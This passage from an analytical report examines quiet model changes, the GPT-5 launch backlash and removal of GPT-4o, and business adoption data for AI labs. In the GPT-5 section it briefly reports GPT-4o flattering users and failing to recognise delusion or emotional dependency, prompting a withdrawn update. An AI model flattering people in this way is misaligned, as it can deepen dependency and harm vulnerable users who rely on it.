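- From August 5, it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic.
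- From August 25, a misconfiguration sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A code change deployed the same day exposed a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown these problems.

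Many users had suspected Anthropic of reducing its models' quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic said it never does this, and nothing in its detailed report on the faults contradicts that. But users who know that labs change models without telling them can't easily tell a bug from deliberate cost-cutting. The report helped, although it came six weeks after the first fault began.

### What happens to people who need stable behavior

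A business that builds software on a model tests its instructions against that model's behavior, so a change to the model can break the software even if the new version is better overall. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started surrounding its code with formatting marks that a person would ignore but a program might try to run.

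The paper also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime," so neither was determining whether the numbers were prime. GPT-4's behavior had changed without a clear loss of ability, but the change would still have caused problems for customers who relied on the old behavior.

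Partial switches are even harder to diagnose. Suppose the old model fails on 2% of a company's requests and the new one on 10%, and the lab sends 20% of the traffic to the new one. The overall failure rate rises only to 3.6%. More than half of the failures come from the new model, but when an engineer reruns a failed request, it goes to the old model four times out of five and will probably work.

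An update can also raise costs without changing the listed price. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept its predecessor's price per token, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost about 40% more per task because it wrote more and took more steps, according to 刘 (2026), in *谷歌又发新模型，Meta AI负责人“挑衅*. Google had given the model a new name and kept 3.7 available, so customers could compare the two. If Google had made the same change silently, customers would have learned of it from their bills. Even though the models had new names, one founder complained that they now changed faster than customers could evaluate them.

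The usual protection against quiet changes is a dated version that the lab promises not to alter. Chen and colleagues could compare March with June only because OpenAI had kept both as dated versions. Researchers who use an undated name may be unable to repeat their own experiment a month later. But dated versions help only if the lab keeps its promise. In May 2025 Google redirected requests for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the new May version, so programmers who had deliberately chosen the March version got the new one.

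Some businesses can't find a stable version to choose. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* describes a developer whose company ran millions of cases through a Google model and who asked in September 2026 whether Google had killed its "enterprise workhorse." On December 1, Google removed Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon from its coding tool Antigravity and reset everyone's usage limits in the same announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (2026).

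### Whether quiet is more honest

There is a good case for releasing a model quietly. A lab that says little can't exaggerate much, and users form their opinions by using the model instead of looking at a chart. OpenAI undersold ChatGPT, and the public worked out for itself that it mattered.

Unannounced A/B tests are also easier to defend than they sound, because the alternative is usually to give everyone the new model at once, which exposes more people to any fault. In a 2019 paper covering 16 studies, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often objected to an experiment comparing two policies even when they did not object to imposing either policy on everyone. Some of the anger at secret tests may come from this inconsistency.

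The first objection to quiet release is that someone who picks GPT-6 Astra from a menu and gets another model has received false information, even if the other model is better. They may rely on it for medical or legal questions because of their experience with GPT-6 Astra. Most chatbot users also haven't agreed to take part in a test the way people in an ordinary medical trial do. They have only accepted terms of service that they probably haven't read.

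Each side is right about some quiet releases. A lab doesn't owe anyone a launch event, so DeepSeek was honest when it simply posted its models for download. Nano-banana was fine too, because users could tell from the silly name that somebody was hiding something. The second "gemini-3.8-flash" is much harder to defend, because it carried a real product's name and could have led people to overrate that product. Silently changing a chatbot that people confide in is worse still, because it could harm them more than a wrong impression of a product would.

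Labs could fix most of this with very little notice:

- Tell users in the settings that they may sometimes get an unreleased model, and let business accounts opt out. The lab doesn't have to say when a test is running, so the feedback stays unbiased.
- Give a test model a code name or its own version number, never the name of another product, and show it in the usage record after the answer.
- On the day an update reaches everyone, publish a dated note on what changed, including known faults and any effect on cost or tone.
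- Keep dated versions unchanged until a published end date, and let chatbot users go back to the previous model for a few weeks. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 showed how much some of them care.
- After a test, say which model it was, how long the test lasted and roughly what share of users it reached.

This notice would tell competitors little, because they can already read the same leaked identifiers as everyone else, and most of the notice comes after the test is over. Google already does something similar for its search engine. It posts the dates of major ranking changes on a public page without explaining how the new rankings work, so website owners at least know when to look for a cause.

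## When a heavily promoted launch disappoints: GPT-5

OpenAI talked publicly about GPT-5 for more than a year before releasing it on August 7, 2025. Within hours, many ChatGPT users wanted the old model back.

### The promises

Sam Altman himself had raised expectations for GPT-5. Windows Central's *Sam Altman Touted GPT-5 as Revolutionary* (2025) recalled that he had called GPT-4 "mildly embarrassing at best" and promised "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be smarter. Many people had expected the model in 2024, and the long wait probably led them to expect more from the new version number.

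Altman had also described GPT-5 more modestly. In a February 12, 2025 post, which the timeline *GPT 5* reproduces, he called it a system that would integrate a lot of OpenAI's existing technology, including its reasoning model o3. Anyone who took that literally would have expected a tidier product rather than a startling new one.

His later hints were less modest. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying station from Star Wars, according to 9to5Mac's *How to watch OpenAI’s ‘longer than usual’ GPT-5 reveal*. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him telling reporters that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while GPT-5 was like "a PhD-level expert." The BBC's correspondent, who had tried the model early, thought it was more of an evolution than a revolution.

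### What went wrong on August 7

The first embarrassment was the charts in the livestream. In one, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for 30.8% (FlowingData, 2025). In a chart about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. According to Futurism's *Off the Charts*, Altman called the errors a "mega chart screwup," and OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post.

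The scores on the coding chart mattered more than the bars. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a set of real programming tasks when it reasoned at length, but only 52.8% when it answered straight away. The older o3 scored 69.1%. A programmer used to o3 therefore got a better model only when GPT-5 reasoned at length.

ChatGPT now chose the model for most users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a router that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how complex the conversation is, what tools the task needs and whether the user has asked it to think hard. The idea was sensible, because most people had never touched the old menu of models. But users couldn't see which model had answered them, and the router broke for part of launch day. Altman wrote the next day that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, in an update that Willison (2025) reproduced.

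ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could choose the reasoning mode themselves for up to 200 messages a week, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025). Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* (2025) reported that they previously had unlimited use of o3 and o4-mini. That seems wrong, since one angry subscriber it quoted remembered "solid daily limits." Still, the new allowance looked small to people who had been able to use several reasoning models.

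The limit and the broken router also made each other worse. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* explains that messages the router sent to the reasoning mode didn't count toward the 200. Those 200 extra messages might have been plenty if the router had worked well, but subscribers had to pick the mode by hand, which counted against their allowance.

OpenAI also removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, as each account received GPT-5. Old conversations reopened in the nearest equivalent among the new models. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period, although programmers could still use the old models through the API.

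### Five days of reversals

A Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history," according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The Reddit user said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Another user, quoted in Fortune (2025), described losing their "only friend overnight with no warning." Others complained about broken workflows, short answers and basic mistakes.

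OpenAI gave way quickly:

| Date in August 2025 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Friday 8 | Altman says the router is working again, and promises to double Plus users' GPT-5 limits, show which model is answering and bring back GPT-4o for Plus users |
| Sunday 10 | Altman announces a rise in the reasoning limit from 200 messages a week to 3,000 |
| Tuesday 12 | GPT-4o returns to the menu for all paying users by default, and Altman promises "plenty of notice" before any future removal |

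OpenAI also let users override the router by choosing between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade* (2025). Altman told reporters at a dinner that week that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout."

He seemed surprised by how attached people were to GPT-4o, but there had been signs. On August 2, about 200 people in San Francisco had held a mock funeral for Claude 3, which Anthropic had just shut off. Public Reddit posts offered more systematic evidence. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT and found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy or companionship began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method would have detected the trend by that October.

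This kind of attachment can be hard to see in average usage figures. OpenAI later reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. That share is small, but the people sending those messages may care far more about losing the model than someone who uses it to fix spreadsheets.

### Expectation–disconfirmation theory

Expectation–disconfirmation theory, set out by the marketing researcher Richard Oliver in 1980, helps explain why a better product can disappoint people. According to the theory, customers are pleased when a product is better than they expected and dissatisfied when it is worse, even if it is good by other standards.

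Expectations also have a second, opposite effect. People who expect something to be good tend to see it more favorably. In a simple version of the theory, let E be the expected quality, P the quality people perceive, and S their satisfaction:

S = aE + b(P − E)

Here a is the strength of the favorable effect and b is that of the reaction to the gap. Rearranging gives S = bP + (a − b)E, so raising expectations makes people less satisfied with the same product if b is larger than a, and more satisfied if a is larger.

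In an invented example with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, users rate a model 7 out of 10. Those who expected a 6 have a satisfaction score of 1.8, and those who expected a 9 have a score of 0.6.

In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg reports that John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, thought GPT-5 would disappoint people because they expected more from "the big version number." Licato thought OpenAI should have called it GPT-4.2.

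The theory is hard to test on GPT-5 because doing so requires knowing what people expected beforehand. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) tried to estimate those expectations from online comments and found that GPT-5 fell well short of them, but only 133 comments stated an expectation. Average sentiment fell from 0.479 to 0.435, a small drop on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1. Only about 2% of comments explicitly expressed disappointed expectations, and one of the most common phrases was "Used to work better," which compares GPT-5 with an older product rather than with anything Altman promised.

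The theory is too broad to show how much of the anger in August came from hype. People expect their favorite model to still be there tomorrow, so removing it also creates a gap between expectation and experience. Almost everything else that went wrong that month fits the theory too.

### Four causes of the backlash

The backlash had at least four possible causes: inflated expectations, the router failure, the loss of a familiar product and reduced allowances. The evidence is strongest for the loss of a familiar product. Users asked for an older model by name, even though it did worse on most tests, and better routing or a larger allowance of GPT-5 would not have brought it back.

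*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6.3% did both. The campaign was therefore about practical use as well as attachment. These percentages can't be used to estimate how common attachment was among ChatGPT users in general, because people who were only annoyed about message limits had little reason to join a campaign to save GPT-4o.

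It is also unclear what the campaigners had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading their reaction as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgment that GPT-5 was less capable. But some people used GPT-4o for fiction and role-play, and for them its style was part of its capability. The two models did behave differently, because OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering, four months after it had to withdraw the April update.

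Altman confirmed that the router failure made answers worse on the first day, but it can't explain why people still wanted GPT-4o after OpenAI repaired the router. The system may also have had deeper faults. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, believed the system sometimes split one question between models and combined answers that contradicted each other, though he could not confirm this.

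Complaints about the 200-message limit were specific, and OpenAI seems to have taken them seriously, since it raised the limit fifteenfold. But someone who complained about too few reasoning messages may really have been complaining about the router. The effect of inflated expectations is even harder to isolate. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4. That may be true of the developers he knows, but someone mourning a lost companion probably didn't want a bigger improvement.

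OpenAI made nearly all of the fixes within five days, so their timing doesn't show which ones mattered. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of 668,063 Reddit posts, found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around its successor, GPT-5.1. By then OpenAI had made the model warmer, kept the old one available and chosen a more modest version number, and any of these could have helped. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative had also risen from 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025, so some of the anger would probably have been there anyway.

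OpenAI could learn more about why GPT-5 disappointed people by comparing groups of customers in its own records. API users kept the old models and didn't depend on ChatGPT's router. Free users never got GPT-4o back. Large organizations were due to receive GPT-5 a week later, after the router repair. If API users were just as disappointed as Plus subscribers, for example, the removal of GPT-4o could not have been the main reason.

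### Better scores and a worse mood

Independent tests at the time showed that GPT-5 was one of the best models available, though its lead was often modest. It took first place on LMArena at launch. METR estimated that it could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it was well behind xAI's Grok 4. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* also reported that GPT-5 trailed competitors on some independent tests of abstract reasoning.

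Whether GPT-5 was a big improvement depends on which earlier model it is compared with. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* argued that nobody should have expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because OpenAI had been releasing improvements continually since GPT-4. GPT-5 was an enormous advance over the original GPT-4, which had no extended reasoning, but people were comparing it with o3, which was less than four months old.

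Most users also didn't use the model that produced the headline scores. OpenAI ran its tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience, while free users could choose the reasoning mode for only one message a day. According to an Altman post reported in Dataconomy (2025), the share of users who used reasoning models on a given day rose after the launch from under 1% to 7% for free users, and from 7% to 24% for Plus subscribers. The router therefore introduced many people to better answers, but at least three-quarters of each group still didn't use reasoning on a typical day.

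### The belief that progress had stalled

Some people concluded that AI progress in general was slowing down. You told Goldman that single models were "saturating," and David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that improvements were slowing. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" of a rapid takeoff had been wrong.

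The newsletter Transformer argued that the launch's worst effect might be "a false sense of security" among people like Sacks. It said that officials had started to take very powerful AI seriously because GPT-4, o1 and o3 had each impressed them, and that one bad launch could undo much of that.

The launch plausibly made complacency easier to defend, but there is little evidence that it changed policy. Sacks mainly pointed out that the leading models had similar scores, which would have been true after a smoother launch too. The administration had already published its light-touch AI Action Plan in July. Disappointment also didn't lead everyone to favor less regulation. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), the consultant Said Kaymakci took GPT-5 as proof of a plateau and still called for audits, a federal safety board and mandatory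 notice before companies withdraw models. He reasoned that a company that couldn't manage a product launch shouldn't be trusted with anything more dangerous.

The belief that progress had stalled was wrong, and there was evidence against it at the time. Less than three weeks before the launch, OpenAI had announced that an experimental model other than GPT-5 had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. GPT-5 had to be cheap enough to serve to 700 million people a week, so it was a poor guide to the best OpenAI could build. By late November 2026, OpenAI had published its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Mills had reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Officials had also changed their behavior. In June 2026, ten months after Sacks's post, the US government forced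 Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6.

Licato may still have been right to call GPT-5 GPT-4.2, since those later models don't show that it was a bigger advance than its critics thought. But it was a mistake to judge a whole field's rate of progress by one product, especially one whose first day was partly spoiled by a broken router.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI was more careful when it replaced GPT-5. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept GPT-5 available to paying subscribers for three months. Neowin quoted OpenAI's new policy of giving people "ample space to evaluate what's changed." OpenAI also made the new model friendlier and later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

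On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed.

Most people wouldn't call fifteen days plenty of notice, though users had known for six months that GPT-4o might go. The 0.1% figure also makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among people who could was higher, and 0.1% of every 100 million daily users is 100,000 people. OpenAI did have a reason to retire the model. It had admitted before the GPT-5 launch that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, so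 the people most upset by its removal may have included some it was harming.

Later notices were longer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that on May 28, 2026, it gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. The notes also show that when OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at some settings in January 2026, it accidentally reduced it at the Extended setting too. Subscribers using that setting got less reasoning under the same label for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored it on February 4.

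After the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI changed how it retires models much more than it changed its large claims. Thirteen months after describing GPT-5 as a "PhD-level expert," it launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

### How to replace a model people rely on

Platformer recommended several months' notice before a removal, more control for users, and a label showing which model has answered. The details of the GPT-5 launch suggest a fuller procedure:

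1. **Find out who depends on the old model.** Measure its use among people who can actually choose it, and read what they say about it. A use that makes up 2% of messages can still produce most of the anger.
2. **Offer the new model before removing the old one.** Publish the end date on the day of the launch. Three months is a reasonable minimum for a popular model, with longer for businesses that have to retest their software.
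3. **Change one thing at a time.** If the model, the router, the limits and the menu all change on the same day, neither users nor the lab can tell which one caused a problem.
4. **Compare allowances honestly.** Show what each subscriber could do before and after, including any limit on reasoning. If the total falls, say so before customers work it out.
5. **Give users a way around automatic choices.** Show which model answered, let people pick another, and decide beforehand what happens if the router fails.
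6. **Check again before the final shutdown.** Ask the remaining users what they still can't do with the new model, and help them move their instructions and conversations.

A serious safety problem can justify removing a model faster. Even then, the lab should explain the danger and direct people who relied on the model for emotional support to other help, because losing it overnight can hurt them too.

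## How far publicity wins and keeps customers

ChatGPT kept growing despite the backlash against GPT-5. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 700 million by early August, the figure used in its *How people are using ChatGPT*. Altman put the total at 800 million in early October. The total grew by about 50 million a month both before and after the launch, so neither the publicity nor the anger seems to have changed the pace much. These totals can't show how fast ChatGPT would have grown after a quieter or smoother launch, who paid, or which of the new users stayed.

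### Awareness, trial, payment and continued use

Publicity may have different effects on whether people hear of a chatbot, try it, pay for it and keep using it. No public source tracks the same people through all four steps.

Surveys measure the first two steps. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults which AI tools they had heard of and which they had used in the past 30 days. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,119 US adults in February which chatbots they ever use.

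The best public source on payments to AI companies is the Ramp AI Index. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment to US businesses, and it counts a business as an AI company's customer in any month the business pays that company. Ramp also sometimes publishes cancellation rates, which show how many customers leave. OpenRouter, where people can use many companies' models, can see whether the same users come back.

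The first two columns of figures below are Verasight's, and the last is Pew's.

| Product | Had heard of it, June 2026 | Used it in past 30 days, June 2026 | Ever use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | 45% | 44% |
| Gemini | 83% | 46% | 24% |
| Meta AI | 67% | 11% | 14% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 66% | 20% | 17% |
| Claude | 51% | 9% | 6% |
| Grok | 51% | 8% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 31% | 3% | – |

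Subtracting one survey's figures from the other's would be a mistake, because the dates and wording differ and Verasight asked its 30-day question only of the 96% of people who had heard of at least one tool. Gemini's use, for example, may have grown between February and June, but it probably didn't nearly double. Some of Verasight's respondents may have been thinking of the AI summaries in Google's search results, which 60% of adults in Pew's survey said they read.

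Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys. Of the people in Verasight's survey who had heard of ChatGPT, about 48% had used it in the past month. The equivalent figures were 17% for Claude and 9% for DeepSeek. Verasight ran the survey on June 18 and 19, less than a week after the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Claude had rarely been in the news so much, and half the country recognized the name, but fewer than one in ten people overall had recently used it.

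Payment data have gaps too, since Ramp's figures leave out free AI products and those bundled with something else. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September, while nearly nine in ten people in a McKinsey survey said their organization used it regularly. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) put Google at only 4.5% of businesses and said this was probably an undercount, because many companies get Gemini with their Google Workspace plan.

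Ramp's adoption rate also counts a business with one subscription the same as one that spends millions. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. A lab could therefore add thousands of business customers after a launch and barely increase its revenue.

### What happened after the launches

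ChatGPT is the best example of a quiet launch that won many users. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who used it rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, although Pew changed the question before the 2026 survey. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a jump in businesses' paid AI use after ChatGPT's launch and a steady rise since.

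OpenAI did little to publicize ChatGPT in November 2022, but users and journalists soon publicized it themselves. The case shows that a lab can do without a heavily promoted launch, though its product may still need attention from others. Attention explains only part of the growth, because existing users also sent more messages over time as the models improved and people found new uses for them, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

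DeepSeek also launched R1 quietly, and enormous news coverage followed. A timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) links to a report that the company's app had passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store by January 27, 2025. A chart position reflects how quickly people download an app, not how many keep it. By June 2026, only 3% of Verasight's respondents had used DeepSeek in the past month.

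DeepSeek did much better on OpenRouter, where its models handled 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, about two and a half times as many as those of the next most popular developer of downloadable models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of this use, and programming only a small part. They also found that DeepSeek's models struggled to keep a stable group of early users, so the token count is evidence of heavy use but not of loyalty. The launch therefore looks like a success by OpenRouter's token counts, but still like a brief craze among American consumers.

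Google's image editor of August 2025, known as nano-banana, brought in new users quickly. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, said in early September that it had attracted more than 10 million first-time users. The editor was free, anyone could see within a minute what it did, and people shared the pictures with friends who hadn't tried it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 450 million monthly users for the app in July and 650 million in October. The editor can't account for all of that increase, and a monthly user may have opened the app only once.

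GPT-5 did much less for OpenAI's business sales. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put OpenAI's share of businesses at 35.8% in October 2025, lower than in August. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported a further fall to 34.8% in November. OpenAI reached a new high of 36.8% in December, after releasing GPT-5.1. Anthropic's share grew from about 12% in September to 16.7% in December.

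Ramp's adoption rate is weaker evidence against the launch than it looks. More than a third of the businesses in Ramp's data already paid OpenAI, and they got GPT-5 without having to buy anything new. Even if they liked it and doubled their use of OpenAI's products, the adoption rate would not have changed.

### Anthropic after Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic was growing fast before it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The share of businesses paying the company rose by 4.9 percentage points in February, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, and by 6.3 points in March, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. The monthly gain fell to 3.8 points in April, 2.5 in May and 1.4 in June, and by August it was 0.3.

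Anthropic's customer growth slowed after it announced Mythos Preview, the most talked-about model announcement of the spring, but the announcement probably didn't cause the slowdown. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* says that Claude's users had been suffering frequent outages and usage limits, and gains of six points a month couldn't have lasted long anyway. Most businesses couldn't buy Mythos Preview, only other Claude models, so any benefit from the announcement had to come through Anthropic's reputation.

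Also in April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's data, by 34.4% to 32.3%, and outlets ran stories such as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). That result depended on Ramp's counting method. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a revised method and put Anthropic at 41% for May, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. Those changes imply that, under the new method, OpenAI was still ahead in April, by 39.6% to 38.5%. Ramp's figures are more reliable for the direction of change than for the exact month when one company passed another.

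Fable 5 is the clearest example of a heavily publicized launch that gained little. Anthropic promoted it as a safer version of the feared Mythos. According to Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*, the government's ban only strengthened the belief that the company had built something unprecedented. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in its first month back on sale, Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of the spending. In late August, Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that Fable's share had stalled at about 11%.

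Price is the most likely reason. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about twice as much as Sol, and Anthropic's own cheaper models were good enough for most work. In Ramp's July figures, which Willison reproduced, businesses spent three and a half times as much on Claude Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5.

Experienced customers will still pay for a better model. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, found that models costing more than $15 per million output tokens took 25% of a firm's AI spending soon after it started buying AI, and 64% by its 21st month. But many customers apparently judged that Fable wasn't enough better than Opus or Sol to justify the difference in price. Fable's 11% share of business spending on Anthropic's models was still worth a lot of money, even if the launch had led people to expect more.

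### Switching and staying

A launch that brings in customers is worth much more if they stay. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month in January 2026. If that rate held for a year, each company would keep about 61% of the customers it started with.

The same post found that Anthropic's growth at the time mostly didn't come from taking customers from OpenAI. OpenAI's cancellations were no higher than Anthropic's, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Businesses were adding a second supplier, often because different teams preferred different tools.

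By spring, Ramp found that 52% of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic paid both. Combined with the April adoption figures, this implies that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, down from 79% in January. Ramp also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. First-time buyers choosing between the two companies picked Anthropic about 70% of the time. The overlap shrinks when first-time buyers choose only Anthropic and when customers drop OpenAI.

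*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks three model launches on OpenRouter in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped, then leveled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew mainly by replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so much of its growth came from existing Anthropic customers switching models. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without an obvious drop in the use of competing models, which suggests that they attracted new work.

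Models that gained users quickly didn't always keep them. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they first used a model and tracked how many were active later. Most groups shrank fast, but about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had no such group. Its users left at about the same rate whenever they had joined, even though Fradkin had seen it overtake every model he compared it with. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had promoted with its disputed second place on LMArena, did equally badly. A lab that looked only at the first few weeks would have missed the difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

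Aubakirova and colleagues explain this by suggesting that when a model is the first to do some job well enough, the people who need that job done build their software around it and have little reason to leave. This is plausible, and it would mean that a lab has only a short time after launch to win such customers before competitors catch up. But the people who try a model in its first month may be keener than those who come later, which would produce a similar pattern.

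Some of DeepSeek's users also came back a month or more after leaving, perhaps after trying the alternatives, so a customer who leaves soon after a launch isn't always lost. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than people who pay for ChatGPT and have years of conversations stored there.

### Estimating what a launch added

Even perfect sign-up records don't show how many sign-ups a launch caused. Suppose a lab gets 100,000 sign-ups a day before a launch and 160,000 a day afterward. The simplest estimate is that the launch added 60,000 a day.

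Over the same period, a rival that launched nothing goes from 100,000 sign-ups a day to 120,000. Perhaps the school year has started, or AI has been in the news. If the lab's daily sign-ups would also have risen by 20,000 without its launch, the launch added only 40,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts the rival's change from the lab's.

The method assumes that the two companies would otherwise have grown equally, and that the launch did not affect the rival. The second assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because a launch can spill over in either direction. It might make people curious about chatbots in general, and some of them will sign up with the rival. Or it might attract people who would otherwise have chosen the rival. Both cases below fit the same observed sign-ups:

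| Daily sign-ups | Launch helps the rival | Launch hurts the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Growth each company would have had anyway | 5,000 | 35,000 |
| Effect of the launch on the rival | +15,000 | −15,000 |
| Effect of the launch on the lab | +55,000 | +25,000 |
| Effect on both companies together | +70,000 | +10,000 |

The estimate of 40,000 is too low in the first case and too high in the second, where most of the lab's gain came from its rival. Fradkin says his own before-and-after comparisons similarly assume that nothing else important happened at the same time and that the launch didn't cause people to start or stop using OpenRouter.

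Some of the extra sign-ups may also come from people who would have joined a month later anyway. The launch brings these people in sooner but doesn't increase the number of customers the lab has at the end of the year. Even the correct figure combines the effect of the publicity with the effect of a better model.

A lab could use an experiment to separate, at least partly, the effect of publicity from the effect of the model itself. It could release a model to everyone on the same day, email a random half of its lapsed users about it, and count how many in each half are active three months later. The difference would show the effect of the email, but not of news coverage, because both halves would see that.

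### Experiments with the words "artificial intelligence"

The best-known experiments in this area tested the effect of mentioning AI in product descriptions. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024), in *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, surveyed more than 1,000 US adults about eight categories of products and services. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence." The group that saw those words was less likely to want the television.

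Mentioning AI made people less willing to buy in all eight categories. Mesut Cicek, who led the research, said it did so by lowering their emotional trust in the product. The effect was stronger for purchases that feel risky, such as medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics.

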